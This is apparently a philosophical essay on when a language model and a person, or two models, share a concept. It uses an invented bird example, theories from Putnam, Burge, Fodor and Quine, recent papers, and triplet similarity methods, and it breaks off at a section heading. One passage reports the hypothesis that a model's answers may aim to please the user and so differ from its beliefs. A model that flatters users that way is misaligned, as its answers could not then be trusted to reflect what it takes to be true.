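# Individuating the concepts of language models by their behaviour

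## What it means for two systems to share a concept

A concept is what a system uses to sort things into a kind and to draw inferences about that kind. Someone with the concept of a bird can tell birds from other animals, and will expect an unfamiliar creature to have feathers if told it is a bird. To individuate a concept is to say which concept it is, and so when two people, or a person and a machine, have the same one. Researchers have long asked such questions about infants, animals and patients with brain injuries, and now also ask them about large language models, the artificial neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

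Besides its answers, a language model provides an exact probability for every word it might have produced, evidence that no human subject can give. Whether the answers and probabilities together can show which concepts a model has depends on what we take a concept to be and what counts as two systems sharing one.

### What psychologists and philosophers call a concept

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes three views of what a concept is. The default view in cognitive science is that a concept is a mental representation, an item inside the thinker that stands for something in the world. Other philosophers take a concept to be an ability. On this view, having the concept of a cat means being able to tell cats from non-cats and to draw certain inferences about cats. The third view, which goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege, is that concepts are abstract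 objects, the meanings that words express. The definition above borrows sorting and inferring from the ability view, and leaves open what inside the system produces them.

Psychologists and philosophers ask different questions about concepts. As Shea (2024) explains in *Concepts*, psychologists ask what information people use when they categorise and reason. They first looked for definitions, such as "unmarried eligible male human" for "bachelor", but found satisfying ones for very few words. They then found evidence for prototypes (sets of typical features), remembered examples, and small theories about what makes a thing what it is. For example, children reliably say that an animal born a skunk remains a skunk even after it comes to look and behave like a cat. People seem to draw on all of these on different occasions. Philosophers ask what a concept refers to and why. Shea uses "concept"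 for the representation that refers and "conception" for the information attached to it.

Whether a language model shares a concept with another system depends partly on what "concept" means. If a concept is a body of information, then any difference in what the two systems have stored about birds threatens to make their concepts of birds different. If a concept is instead the thing that refers to birds, the two systems can share it even when their information about birds is quite different.

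### What a language model outputs

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every possible next token,

P(token_i | token_1, token_2, …, token_(i−1)),

and these probabilities sum to 1. To write an answer, the software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the two stages in which developers build a chatbot. Pretraining on enormous quantities of text yields a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training on example conversations and on responses that people have ranked then adapts it for use. Both versions give probabilities for the next token, but not the same probabilities, so a claim about what "the model" outputs has to name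 the version.

The distribution contains more than the visible answer. If "yes" has a probability of 0.94 after one question and 0.60 after another, a reader who sees only the most likely token sees "yes" both times. A *measured probability* is one that a researcher reads directly from the distribution. As Millière and Buckner explain, linguists study grammar this way by giving a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and comparing the probability of "are" with that of "is", without asking the model which sentence is correct. A *stated probability* is one that the model writes in its answer when asked, as in "I am 90% sure that a penguin is a bird". The model produces that statement as a string of tokens, and nothing in the mechanism forces the 90% to equal the measured probability of "yes". Both count as *elicited probabilities* when the aim is to learn how a model applies a concept,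 though the methods for obtaining them have their own difficulties.

### A person, two models and four items

Suppose a researcher asks a person and two language models, A and B, whether each of four things is a bird, and then asks two questions about an unknown creature called Tib. All the numbers below are invented. Each model's number is its probability of answering "yes" divided by its total probability of answering "yes" or "no". The researcher can't measure the person's probabilities directly, so her number is the share of "yes" answers she gives when asked repeatedly.

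| Question | Person | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a robin a bird? | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Is a penguin a bird? | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Is a bat a bird? | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Is a toy duck a bird? | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Tib is a bird. Can Tib fly? | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Tib can fly. Is Tib a bird? | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

We can reasonably use fractions to describe how a person applies a concept, because the same person may answer the same question differently at different times. *The Elements of Cognition*, a psychology textbook from Thompson Rivers University, cites experiments in which people repeatedly answered questions such as "Is an olive a fruit?" and changed their minds about borderline items up to 22% of the time.

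The *extension* of a concept is the set of things it applies to. If the researcher counts any value above 0.5 as a "yes", the person and both models all include the robin and the penguin and exclude the bat and the toy duck. This agreement depends on the cutoff, since at 0.7 model B's set shrinks to the robin alone. The agreement has also been tested on only these four items, so it may not hold for others.

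Even a complete list would leave a further difficulty. Shea points out that "picking out" can mean either how a thinker classifies things, which can be wrong, or what a concept refers to. On a widely held view, somebody who believes that arthritis can occur in muscles has a concept that refers to inflammation of the joints, and is mistaken about it. Similarly, the table leaves open whether the 0.40 for a bat is model B's partial error about birds or a sign that B's concept is of something slightly different.

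The two models also differ in *graded membership*, the degree to which they treat an item as falling under the concept. For people, robins are typical birds and penguins atypical ones, and people classify atypical items more slowly and less accurately. The gradient from robin to penguin is steep in model B and shallow in model A. But the probability of "yes" need not measure membership. The toy duck is a hard case because the question has a strict reading, about living creatures, and a loose one, about what the toy depicts. Suppose that model A's output mixes them, with weight 0.30 on the loose reading, where "yes" is certain, and 0.70 on the strict reading, where "yes" has a probability of 0.07. The overall probability of "yes" is 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.07, or about 0.35, which would mostly reflect uncertainty about the question rather than partial membership.

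The rows about Tib bear on *conceptual role*, the pattern of inferences and associations that links one concept to others. Model B almost always infers "flies" from "bird", and it infers "bird" from "flies" nearly as readily. Model A makes both inferences about as readily as the person does. This would explain B's other numbers, since not flying would lower the penguin's number and flying would raise the bat's. The full role of "bird" also includes feathers, eggs, nests and much else, so two rows show only a small part of it. Still, they distinguish the two models, which the yes-or-no verdicts did not.

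Something similar happens in people. *Avoiding Conflict*, a paper on how speakers coordinate without agreeing on concepts, cites evidence that some brain pathologies damage either inferential or referential competence with words and leave the other intact. Shea thinks the success of language models makes it more plausible that speakers broadly share inferential roles, because the models learn only from how words occur with other words. He adds that this does not show that the models understand anything.

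A *representation* is an internal state of a model, usually a vector (a list of numbers) of activations, that carries information the model uses. Machine-learning practitioners often apply the word to any activation pattern that correlates with a feature of the input. Millière and Buckner also require that the state reliably carry information about the feature and that this information guide what the system does next. Researchers test whether the information is present by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to recover the feature from the activations. To test whether the model uses the information, they change the activations and check whether its behaviour changes. In one experiment that Millière and Buckner cite, erasing the information about singular and plural from a model's activations impaired its subject-verb agreement. A similar test for "bird" would be to find a pattern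 that distinguishes text about birds from other text, erase it, and see whether the penguin's 0.94 falls.

Millière and Buckner also require that a genuine representation can be wrong, and neither test shows that the state can be. In their example, flies usually cause a certain neural state in a frog, but bees sometimes cause it too. If the state stands for whatever causes it, it stands for flies-or-bees and can never be wrong. Calling the frog's response to a bee a mistake requires an account of what the state is for. Model B's bat raises the same problem, and for a language model that account has to come from its training.

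### Having a concept, sharing it and carrying it

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) treats two questions as central to the debate: whether language models have concepts with the key properties of human ones, and how the models represent and organise these concepts and link them to behaviour. Whether two systems share a concept is a separate question, and evidence on any one of the three can leave the other two open.

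To judge whether a system has a concept at all, psychologists often look for generalisation. In an example from Noba's *Categories and Concepts*, a person who learns that one projector has a halogen bulb will extend the fact to other projectors. A system that stored the fact about only one projector would lack what concepts provide. Many philosophers also require free recombination, so that a thinker who can think that the bat chased the bird can also think that the bird chased the bat. Some critics reply that language models merely match patterns. Millière and Buckner grant that success on a test can come from shallow regularities, but they reject the inference from "developers trained it to predict tokens" to "all it does is predict tokens", because it confuses the training objective with what the trained system does. The abstract of a talk, *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?*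 (2026), offers a more empirical reason for doubt, which is that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any naturally intelligent system. The abstract gives no data, so this claim still needs to be checked.

Model B might pass every test of generalisation and recombination and still have a concept that differs from a person's, one that gives too much weight to flying. Whether a model shares a concept with a person, or with another model, depends on which comparison is decisive, and philosophers disagree about this. Rey (1998), in *Concepts*, describes theorists who locate sharing in the social environment and others who divide a concept into an internal and an external component.

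Two systems can share a concept without sharing the internal state that carries it. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that one concept can "receive different mental representations in different individuals". Network A's vectors may contain more numbers than network B's, and the seventeenth number in one may have no counterpart in the other. Locating a state also does not settle which concept it carries. Living birds are the only living animals with feathers, so a pattern that separates birds from other animals also separates feathered animals from unfeathered ones.

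### People as a yardstick

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,799 people online and gave each a single target, either an animal or a US politician. A participant given "finch" saw 36 pairs of other animals, such as a whale and a penguin, and chose the one in each pair that was more similar to a finch. Every question came up twice. Participants repeated their own answer 88% of the time, so they were not guessing, yet two people picked at random agreed on only 50% of the judgements. A statistical model that grouped participants by their answers found between 5 and 13 groups for the animal words. The chance that two people belonged to the same group ranged from about 14% to 70%, depending on the animal. Celeste Kidd, one of the researchers, put the figure for penguins at around 12% in Scientific American's *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding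 of Even a Simple Concept*. Participants mostly failed to notice how much others disagreed with them. Over most of the range of actual agreement, they expected about two-thirds of others to give the same answer.

These figures concern similarity. Participants in that experiment did not have to say whether a penguin is a bird, and people from different groups might agree on every such case. In a second experiment, with 1,000 participants, most agreed that seals are slippery and not feathered, but they split over whether seals are graceful. Fine-grained conceptual role therefore varies a lot between people, but Marti and colleagues give much weaker grounds for thinking that extensions vary as much. In comparisons between a model and people, the spread among people matters as much as their average. Model A's gap of 0.15 from the person on the toy duck is hard to interpret without knowing how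 far apart two people usually are.

### Instructions and audits in ordinary words

People use ordinary language both to instruct models and to check them. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules. It therefore relies on words such as "honest" and "harm". When Anthropic uses an ethical term without specifying it further, it generally intends the term to mean "whatever it normally does when used in that context". This approach assumes that the model applies such words to roughly the same cases as people do, including cases that nobody thought to list.

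Anthropic specifies some of what "honest" means for Claude instead of relying entirely on ordinary usage. It acknowledges in the document that many people accept white lies but rules them out for Claude, which makes "honest" stricter than it is in common speech. It also settles some borderline cases, though no document can list them all. For example, a model that explains what a tarot card means, where the context makes the framework clear, is not deceiving anyone about whether tarot works.

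The bird example shows how a difference between two models can stay hidden. Suppose an operator tells both models to delete every bird from a list, and each deletes every item it scores above 0.5. Both delete the robin and the penguin, so a check on this instruction would find no difference between them. The operator then asks them to delete anything that might be a bird, and the cutoff drops to 0.3. Model A now also deletes the toy duck, and model B also deletes the bat.

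This problem also affects audits. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, note that people use evidence about what machines understand to make claims about their safety. Developers can also use one model to grade another's answers. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 answers are plainly harmful, 920 are plainly harmless and 60 are borderline. Two grading models agree on every plain case, but the first counts 10 of the borderline answers as harmful and the second counts 50. They agree on at least 94% of the answers, but the first reports a harm rate of 3% and the second reports 7%.

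## Philosophical arguments about what makes concepts the same

If one grading model counts 10 of a set of borderline answers as harmful and another counts 50, the models may share the concept of harm and disagree about particular answers, or they may have slightly different concepts. The counts fit both descriptions, so choosing between them requires a criterion for when concepts are the same. Philosophers have proposed several criteria and disagree about whether sameness depends on a system's surroundings, its internal organisation or its behaviour.

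### Reference and the linguistic community

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* defines externalism as the view that what goes on inside a person's body, including her brain, does not entirely determine what goes on in her mind. The best-known argument for it grew out of Hilary Putnam's work on the meanings of words. *Externalism About Mental Content*, in the same encyclopedia, describes his thought experiment about Twin Earth, a remote planet that in 1750 matches Earth in every way except that the liquid in its rivers and lakes has a different chemical composition. Nobody in 1750 could detect the difference, so a person on Earth and her double on Twin Earth say the same things about "water". Putnam held that their words still refer to different liquids.

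Tyler Burge extended the argument to social facts. In a version of his case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jane suspects that she has arthritis in her thigh, which is a mistake because arthritis affects only joints. If she had grown up with the same internal history among people who also used "arthritis" for thigh ailments, her belief would be about a different condition and might be true. Burge concluded that what Jane's concept refers to depends partly on how her community uses the word.

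If Putnam and Burge are right, giving the same answers is neither necessary nor sufficient for sharing a concept. Jane and her doctor share the concept of arthritis even though they disagree about whether it can occur in the thigh. By the same reasoning, model B's 0.40 for the bat could simply be an error about birds. Critics can reply that Jane would think and act the same way in both communities, so something about her concept stays the same. Theorists who divide a concept into an internal and an external component accept both points.

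Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that social externalism extends to chatbots. A person can think about arthritis, even if she partly misunderstands it, because she uses a public word and would accept a doctor's correction. A medical triage chatbot could do something similar. Suppose it calls a felt-pen mark on a user's arm a tattoo, the user corrects it, and it stops applying the word to such marks. Butlin thinks its concept refers to tattoos because its use of the word follows ours. He treats the fact that the chatbot has never seen skin as one more kind of incomplete understanding, which social externalists already allow.

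Butlin did not extend the argument to pure language models such as GPT-3, because their function differs from a chatbot's. On the theory he adopts, an internal state represents rashes only if its function is to carry information about rashes, and the functions of a system's parts depend on the function of the whole. A triage chatbot has to diagnose people correctly, so it needs states that track their skin. Developers trained GPT-3 only to continue text, so its states need to track only words. GPT-3 can correctly say that Richard I was king before John, which Butlin attributes to its information about which sentences are common. Putting GPT-3 to medical use later would not change its function, because a use that did not shape a system is not its function in the relevant sense. Function therefore determines whether a system represents the world, and the system's deference to other speakers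 then helps determine which public concept it has.

The step from "trained to predict text" to "has no function concerning the world" is doubtful. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that representing the world could be a means of predicting words. Knowing physics helps predict a physics textbook, so training could select for states that track physical facts. Butlin could answer that those states have the function of tracking sentences about physics. Outputs alone would not settle that dispute, since both descriptions predict the same text. Millière and Buckner report another view, due to Mollo and Millière, that fine-tuning on human preferences can supply the missing function because it rewards factual accuracy. Today's chatbots are language models with such additional training, so on this view the post-trained version of a network could have a function concerning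 the world that the base version lacks.

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, finds it absurd to hold that fine-tuned models understand language but base models do not. If a base model already handled dialogue so well that fine-tuning left every parameter unchanged, the models before and after would be identical, yet only the second would understand language. If people then copied both files, only the copies of the second would understand language, even though all the copies would be identical.

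Externalists already accept from Twin Earth that internally identical subjects can have different concepts, so the fact that two copies of a model are internally identical can't by itself refute them. Butlin can also answer more directly that fine-tuning that changed nothing did not shape the model. On his own definition, it arguably gave the model no new function, so neither copy understands. Søgaard anticipates this kind of reply. If fine-tuning must have some effect, then a change to one parameter in a billion, at the hundredth decimal place, could separate a model that understands from one that does not. To avoid this, Butlin would have to say how much influence is enough, or allow that having a concept comes in degrees.

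A more permissive externalism avoids the boundary. Mandelkern and Linzen, as summarised by Millière and Buckner, hold that a model's words can refer if the model counts as part of a linguistic community in which those words have the right history. Søgaard objects that causal contact with text is then too easy a condition to meet. A model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would qualify. On this view, almost any two models trained on English would also share almost every concept that English has a word for, and their answers could hardly be evidence against this.

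Behaviour provides more evidence where deference matters. A researcher could tell model B that zoologists do not count bats as birds, then check whether its 0.40 falls and whether its inferences about bats change too. A model that adjusts both has a disposition that Burge's and Butlin's accounts require. The test is limited because an ordinary conversation does not change a model's weights, so the correction may not carry over to the next conversation.

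### Conceptual role and the problem of holism

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that what makes a concept the one it is is mainly its relations to other concepts. For example, a postage stamp could be made of clear glass or be too small to see, and intelligent ants might use a pheromone as a stamp. No list of things that people have called stamps covers these cases, yet we recognise them at once. They all share a role, which is to be paid for and attached to a letter so that the letter will be delivered. This role relates stamps to concepts such as payment and delivery. When credit cards became a new form of payment, people knew straight away that they could buy stamps with them. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional aspect of a concept's role, important for some concepts and absent from others.

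They define the role by relations among a system's internal states, so nobody can determine a model's concepts from its architecture, training data or training objective. Behaviour is only evidence of the role. For example, Millière and Buckner describe Ned Block's imaginary machine "Blockhead", which converses by looking up each input in a giant database of stored replies. Blockhead could match model A's answers about Tib exactly without having a state for "bird" that leads to a state for "flies". Real language models are not lookup tables, since they produce text that was absent from their training data. But two networks might still reach the same answers through differently related states, and theorems are needed to establish how far outputs rule this out.

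Piantadosi and Hill argue that text can reveal conceptual roles because human conceptual roles helped to produce it. They compare learning the roles to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which gravity produces. The comparison makes it plausible that a learner could recover some of the roles, but it does not show which ones any given model has recovered. Millière and Buckner add that in Block's own version of conceptual role theory, the roles extend from sensory inputs to behavioural outputs, and language models have neither in any straightforward sense.

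Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised a different objection, the problem of holism. A person uses the concept "bird" in inferences about feathers, eggs and flight, and also in inferences that depend on whatever she happens to believe about the pigeons on her roof. If only some of these inferences make the concept what it is, we need a principled way to separate them from mere beliefs about birds, and Fodor and Lepore thought nobody had found one. If every inference counts, two systems share a concept only if they share them all, and no two systems do. The person and model A would then have different concepts, because they are at 0.85 and 0.80 on whether Tib can fly. The person's own concept would also change when she learned something new about penguins. Disagreement would be hard to describe too, because two people who disagree about birds need a common subject.

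The natural reply is that similarity of role is enough. Piantadosi and Hill come close to this view in their account of "water". When people learned that water is H₂O, they enriched a concept they already had, and no sharp line separates a poorer version from a richer one. We can measure this similarity. On the two questions about Tib, model A's answers differ from the person's by 0.05 on average and model B's by 0.26, so A's concept is closer in role to the person's.

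However, this measurement depends on how much a researcher counts toy ducks compared with flight. The person puts the toy duck at 0.20 and the models put it at 0.35 and 0.05, so on this item both models are equally far from her. The weight it gets therefore affects how far apart the two models come out. Fodor and Lepore also made a deeper objection, that comparing the inference from "bird" to "flies" across two systems assumes that both mean the same by "flies". If similarity of role has to settle that as well, the comparison has no fixed starting point. A defender could try to match all the concepts of two systems at once, using only the pattern of relations within each, and researchers have tested whether this works in practice. The appeal to similarity gives up the idea that sharing a concept is all-or-nothing. This is a small loss for comparing models, provided that researchers say which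 inferences they measured and how they weighted them.

### The argument from missing intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that the words language models produce have no meanings to compare. They claim that words have meaning on a particular occasion only if someone produces them with the right intentions, and that language models lack these intentions.

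Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example concerns the word "bat". Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Her listeners will take her to mean the cricket bat, which would make her sentence true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that most people would still call it false, because she meant the animal. They argue more generally that any string of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something has to connect a speaker to one set of conventions. For ordinary speakers the connection is *implicit*. Sita has a concept of the animal and another of the sports equipment, and whichever one explains her utterance determines what she said.

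Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons why a model couldn't have a similar implicit intention. They say that tokenisation splits text into pieces that need not be units of meaning, and that "bat" gets the same vector whether the text is about caves or cricket. The claim about "bat" is true only at the input. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, a word's initial embedding carries no information about its neighbours, but each layer then updates it with information from the surrounding text. By the later layers, "bat" can have different vectors in the two contexts. If that difference also explains what the model writes next, the model has at least part of what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require of an implicit intention. They also cite the randomness in how software picks tokens, which can lead a model to contradict itself on different occasions. But people also change their minds about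 borderline cases, so variation alone can't show that a speaker means nothing.

Their deeper claim still holds. Separating two uses of "bat" does not make a state refer to flying mammals, because someone could interpret the vectors in many ways. They make the same objection to explaining meaning by conceptual role. Suppose a model follows the logical rules for "and", inferring "A and B" from A and B, and each of them from "A and B". An AND-gate in an electrical circuit has the same structure, with high and low voltage in place of true and false. So the pattern means conjunction only if the items it links already express propositions.

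Several philosophers reject the first premise instead. Among those Millière and Buckner survey, Koch argues that a model's design can take the place of an intention, because developers build models to continue the patterns of past usage. Pepp drops the requirement and holds that mechanical repetition can pass on reference. Lederman and Mahowald treat a model's output as having derived meaning, somewhat as a photocopy does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a photocopier preserves the meaning of a page only because it barely alters the text, whereas a model assembles new text. They also imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with English syntax and very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as ours, training would produce the same model, so they conclude that the model is not sensitive to meaning.

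The English* case counts against the claim that models respond to meaning as such. It has the same form as Twin Earth, and externalists conclude from such cases that the outputs of identical models trained by two communities would differ in meaning. So the case does not show that the outputs mean nothing.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye use "ersatz meaning" for the meaning that readers assign to a model's outputs. If they are right, similar outputs from two models show only that readers would assign those outputs similar meanings. An auditor could still compare outputs to find out whether two graders will flag the same answers, but the auditor would not be comparing the graders' concepts.

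### Interpretation and dispositions

Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett gave behaviour the largest role. Davidson's interpreter works out a speaker's beliefs and meanings together, assuming that the speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent. Dennett treats a system as a rational agent and asks how well doing so predicts its behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein summarise the view Davidson and Dennett share as saying that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain sufficiently complex behaviour, and that whether it has internal states of a certain kind is not directly relevant. For concepts, this means that the best overall interpretation of what a system says and does determines which concepts it has.

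For example, we could interpret Model B as meaning by "bird" what the person means, or as meaning "flying animal". The table compares Model B's six answers with the person's and with those of an ideal speaker who uses "bird" to mean "flying animal".

| Question | Model B | Person | "Flying animal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a robin a bird? | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Is a penguin a bird? | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0 |
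| Is a bat a bird? | 0.40 | 0.03 | 1 |
| Is a toy duck a bird? | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Tib is a bird. Can Tib fly? | 0.97 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Tib can fly. Is Tib a bird? | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Sum of differences from model B | | 1.40 | 1.40 |

The two readings fit equally well, so an interpreter would look for more behaviour. If model B also writes that penguins are birds that cannot fly, the "flying animal" reading makes it contradict itself, and the interpreter would prefer the ordinary reading. If both readings still fit everything a system could ever say or do equally well, Davidson and Dennett would not look for a hidden fact to decide between them.

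The standard difficulty for this view is Blockhead, an imagined machine that converses by looking up its replies in a table. Its conversation would support the same interpretations as a person's, but many philosophers deny that a lookup table has concepts. Cappelen and Dever, whose work Millière and Buckner discuss, are willing to rely on ordinary interpretation for language models. They argue that we say a chatbot answered a question, and that answering involves a whole network of beliefs and intentions.

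Goldstein and Levinstein require more than this. To assess whether models have beliefs, desires and intentions, they look for both internal representations and stable dispositions to act. They are confident that models have internal representations. They consider theories that require a representation to carry information, cause behaviour, support reasoning, mirror the structure of what it represents or result from a process of selection, and they argue that language models meet each condition. They find the evidence for stable dispositions inconclusive. Software agents built on language models now plan and carry out long programming tasks, which suggests that they have goals. But users set those goals, many agents start each session with no memory of the last, and small changes in wording can produce very different behaviour.

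They take this instability to be potentially the most serious threat, and they sketch two replies. The first is that each session creates a different agent, with its own beliefs and desires. The second is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, lies behind the varying answers, so the model's answers can differ from its beliefs. Each reply makes it harder to identify concepts. If every session is a separate agent, "the model's concept of a bird" may not be a single thing, and averaging over many prompts could mix several concepts together. If the model's answers are meant to please the user, its 0.40 for a bat may reflect what it expects the user to want. A researcher could examine both possibilities by separately varying the wording and the user's apparent wishes.

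### What behaviour leaves open

W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But the word could also mean "undetached rabbit parts" or "brief stage in a rabbit's life", since both are present whenever a rabbit is. Asking "Is this the same gavagai as that?" doesn't settle the matter, because the words the linguist translates as "the same as" could instead mean "part of the same animal as". With enough such adjustments, each translation fits everything the speakers say. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct.

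Nelson Goodman's word "grue" applies to a thing if someone first examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The two words lead to different predictions about the colour of emeralds first examined after that date, and past observations alone do not favour either prediction.

Saul Kripke applied a similar idea to rules. Let "x quus y" equal x + y when both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, her answers fit both plus and quus, so they do not show which she meant. Yet she should answer 68 + 57 with 125 if she meant plus and 5 if she meant quus.

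A researcher can give a language model the prompt "68 + 57" and read off the probabilities of its possible answers. This rules out one deviant rule but leaves others that diverge from addition only at larger numbers. A model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum input length has finitely many possible prompts, so in principle a researcher could record all its dispositions. In practice, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and an input of 1,000 tokens allow about 10^4,699 prompts, which is far too many to record. Even a complete record would not answer Kripke, because dispositions include mistakes, and a model that answered "5" might be following quus correctly or adding badly. Further tests can rule out particular rivals of the "grue" and "quus" kind, but Quine designed his alternative translations to fit all possible tests.

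Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, uses underdetermination to argue that language models understand nothing. He describes a language as a one-to-one mapping L from a set K of N concepts to a set W of N words. What speakers say also produces a table of probabilities,

P_ij = Pr(next word is w_i | context c_j).

On Nissani's account, people learn K, L, W and P, while a language model receives W and learns only P. He considers two communities in completely different worlds, with no concept in common. He argues that their concept sets could be the same size and their probability tables approximately equal. Since words are arbitrary labels, the two communities could also use the same words. A model trained on P could not then determine whether a word stands for a concept from the first world or the second. Nissani concludes that the model's words are detached from meaning.

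Two unrelated worlds could easily produce the same table of next-word probabilities if the language had only two words. The words could mean lightning and thunder in one world and a sneeze and a blessing in the other, with the second word following the first 90% of the time in both. But with 10,000 words, almost 100 million independent probabilities have to match even if contexts are only one word long, and longer contexts add far more. Nissani supports the possibility of such a match with the principle that what exists is possible. However, the existence of one such table shows only that the table is possible, not that a wholly unrelated world could produce it too.

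Even if we grant the coincidence, an externalist can say that the model's words refer to things in whichever world supplied its training text. A conceptual role theorist can dispute that two sets of concepts with exactly matching relations are wholly different, since they have the same roles. Nissani's contrast with people also depends on his assumption that a model learns nothing corresponding to K. The internal representations that Goldstein and Levinstein describe are evidence against this assumption, and his argument from P does not address them.

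Nissani therefore proves no more than Quine did. Quine's linguist could observe both speakers and their surroundings, and this evidence still did not settle the translation. Nissani allows his model only text, which is weaker evidence, so its failure to settle meaning is less surprising. Quine's conclusion also applies to people, whom Nissani exempts by stating at the outset that they learn both the concepts and the mapping. His argument does show that a next-word distribution, without its history, does not identify the things the words are about.

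### How the positions combine

Several of these arguments address different questions, so one person can accept more than one of them. Søgaard classifies positions by four yes-or-no questions: whether language models have inferential semantics (a grasp of how expressions relate to each other), whether their words refer because of internal structure, whether their words refer because of external causes, and whether only chatbots' words refer because of external causes. This allows 16 combinations, or 12 if the last two exclude each other. Søgaard finds defenders for only five and adds a sixth of his own. The last column of the table applies each position to the question of when two models share a concept.

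| Position | What gives the words meaning | When two models share a concept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Never |
| 2 | Inferential relations only | When the roles are similar enough |
| 3 | Inferential relations, and reference through internal structure | When their structures match the same part of the world |
| 4 | Inferential relations, and reference through a history of use | When their words have the same history |
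| 5 | As in position 4, but with reference for chatbots only | When, in addition, both are chatbots |
| 6 | Inferential relations, internal structure and history together | It depends on the concept |

Hattiangadi and Schoubye belong with the first position, since they deny that even a model's "and" means conjunction. Søgaard places Piantadosi and Hill in the second, although they allow that reference is part of some roles. Mandelkern and Linzen hold the fourth and Butlin the fifth. Interpretationism has no row because it concerns what would make any of these attributions correct.

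Søgaard rejects the first position because models are too small to memorise their training data and still succeed on new text, which takes some grasp of how expressions relate. He bases his case for internal reference on structural similarity. If the geometry of a model's vectors resembles that of images or of another language, a researcher can map one onto the other. Max Newman objected in 1928 that structure alone is too easy to match, because someone with enough objects can always define relations among them that copy any pattern. Søgaard replies that the distance measure between a model's vectors is fixed and that the relations must be recognisable ones, such as distance in space or one thing being a kind of another. The second condition matters more, because fixing the measure inside the model still leaves a free choice of relations in the world. He claims that such a mapping is evidence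 for "weak" reference, meaning reference to some other representation of the world, such as a set of image vectors. He leaves open whether models refer to the world itself.

Søgaard holds that internal structure more naturally fixes concepts such as colours, while histories of use more naturally fix proper names. Two models could share a concept of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano even if one wrongly credits him with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, so long as both took the name from texts about him. They would share a concept of red only if red were related to orange, pink and the other colours in similar ways in both models. "Bird" plausibly depends on both factors. Model B learned the word from the same kind of text as others did, which is a reason to call its 0.40 for a bat a mistake. But it links birds to flight unusually strongly, which is a reason to say it has a different concept.

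## Similarity judgements and word ratings from humans and models

In the invented example, six answers were enough to show that model B links "bird" to "flies" more strongly than the person does. To look for such differences in real systems, researchers have to measure how hundreds of concepts relate to one another. Psychologists have long measured these relations by asking people to compare items, rate words on scales or list what a word brings to mind. All these tasks can be done in writing, so researchers can also give them to language models.

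### From choices to a map

In a *triplet judgement*, someone picks the odd one out among three items, or says which of two items is closer to a third, such as whether a robin is more like a penguin or a bat. The robin, the penguin, the bat and the toy duck give twelve questions of the second kind, because each item can be compared with three different pairs of the others.

Each answer limits where the items can go on a map. If a person says that a robin is more like a penguin than like a bat, the robin has to lie nearer to the penguin than to the bat. An algorithm starts with arbitrary positions and moves the items until the distances predict the answers as well as possible. It allows for inconsistent answers by treating each choice as partly random. When the penguin and the bat are equally far from the robin, each answer has a probability of 0.5, and as the bat moves away, the probability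 of "penguin" rises towards 1.

Suppose the algorithm puts the four items at these points on a line.

| Item | Person | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Toy duck | 0 | 0 |
| Penguin | 3 | 2 |
| Robin | 4 | 6 |
| Bat | 7 | 7 |

On these positions the person and model B agree on ten of the twelve questions. They disagree about whether a robin is more like a penguin or a bat, and about whether a penguin is more like a robin or a toy duck. The distances between all the pairs make up each system's *similarity structure*. A researcher can compare the two structures by correlating their six distances, which gives 0.63 (1 would be a perfect match). She can also shift and stretch model B's line to fit the person's as closely as possible. It then accounts for 86% of the variation in the person's positions, but neither figure shows that the disagreement is about flight.

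A line is too simple for most concepts, because a robin resembles a penguin in one respect and a bat in another. Researchers therefore use maps with many dimensions. One method for odd-one-out choices gives each item a score of zero or more on every dimension. To get the similarity of two items, it multiplies their scores on each dimension and adds up the products. If the dimensions were "birdlike" and "flying", a robin might score (2, 1), a penguin (1, 0) and a bat (0, 1). The similarity would be 2 for the robin and penguin, 1 for the robin and bat, and 0 for the penguin and bat. The probability that someone pairs the robin with the penguin, and so picks the bat as the odd one out, would be

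e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 0.67.

In practice nobody names the dimensions in advance. The algorithm finds scores that make the observed choices probable. A penalty on large scores pushes most scores to zero, which makes the remaining ones easier to interpret.

### A human map and 77 models

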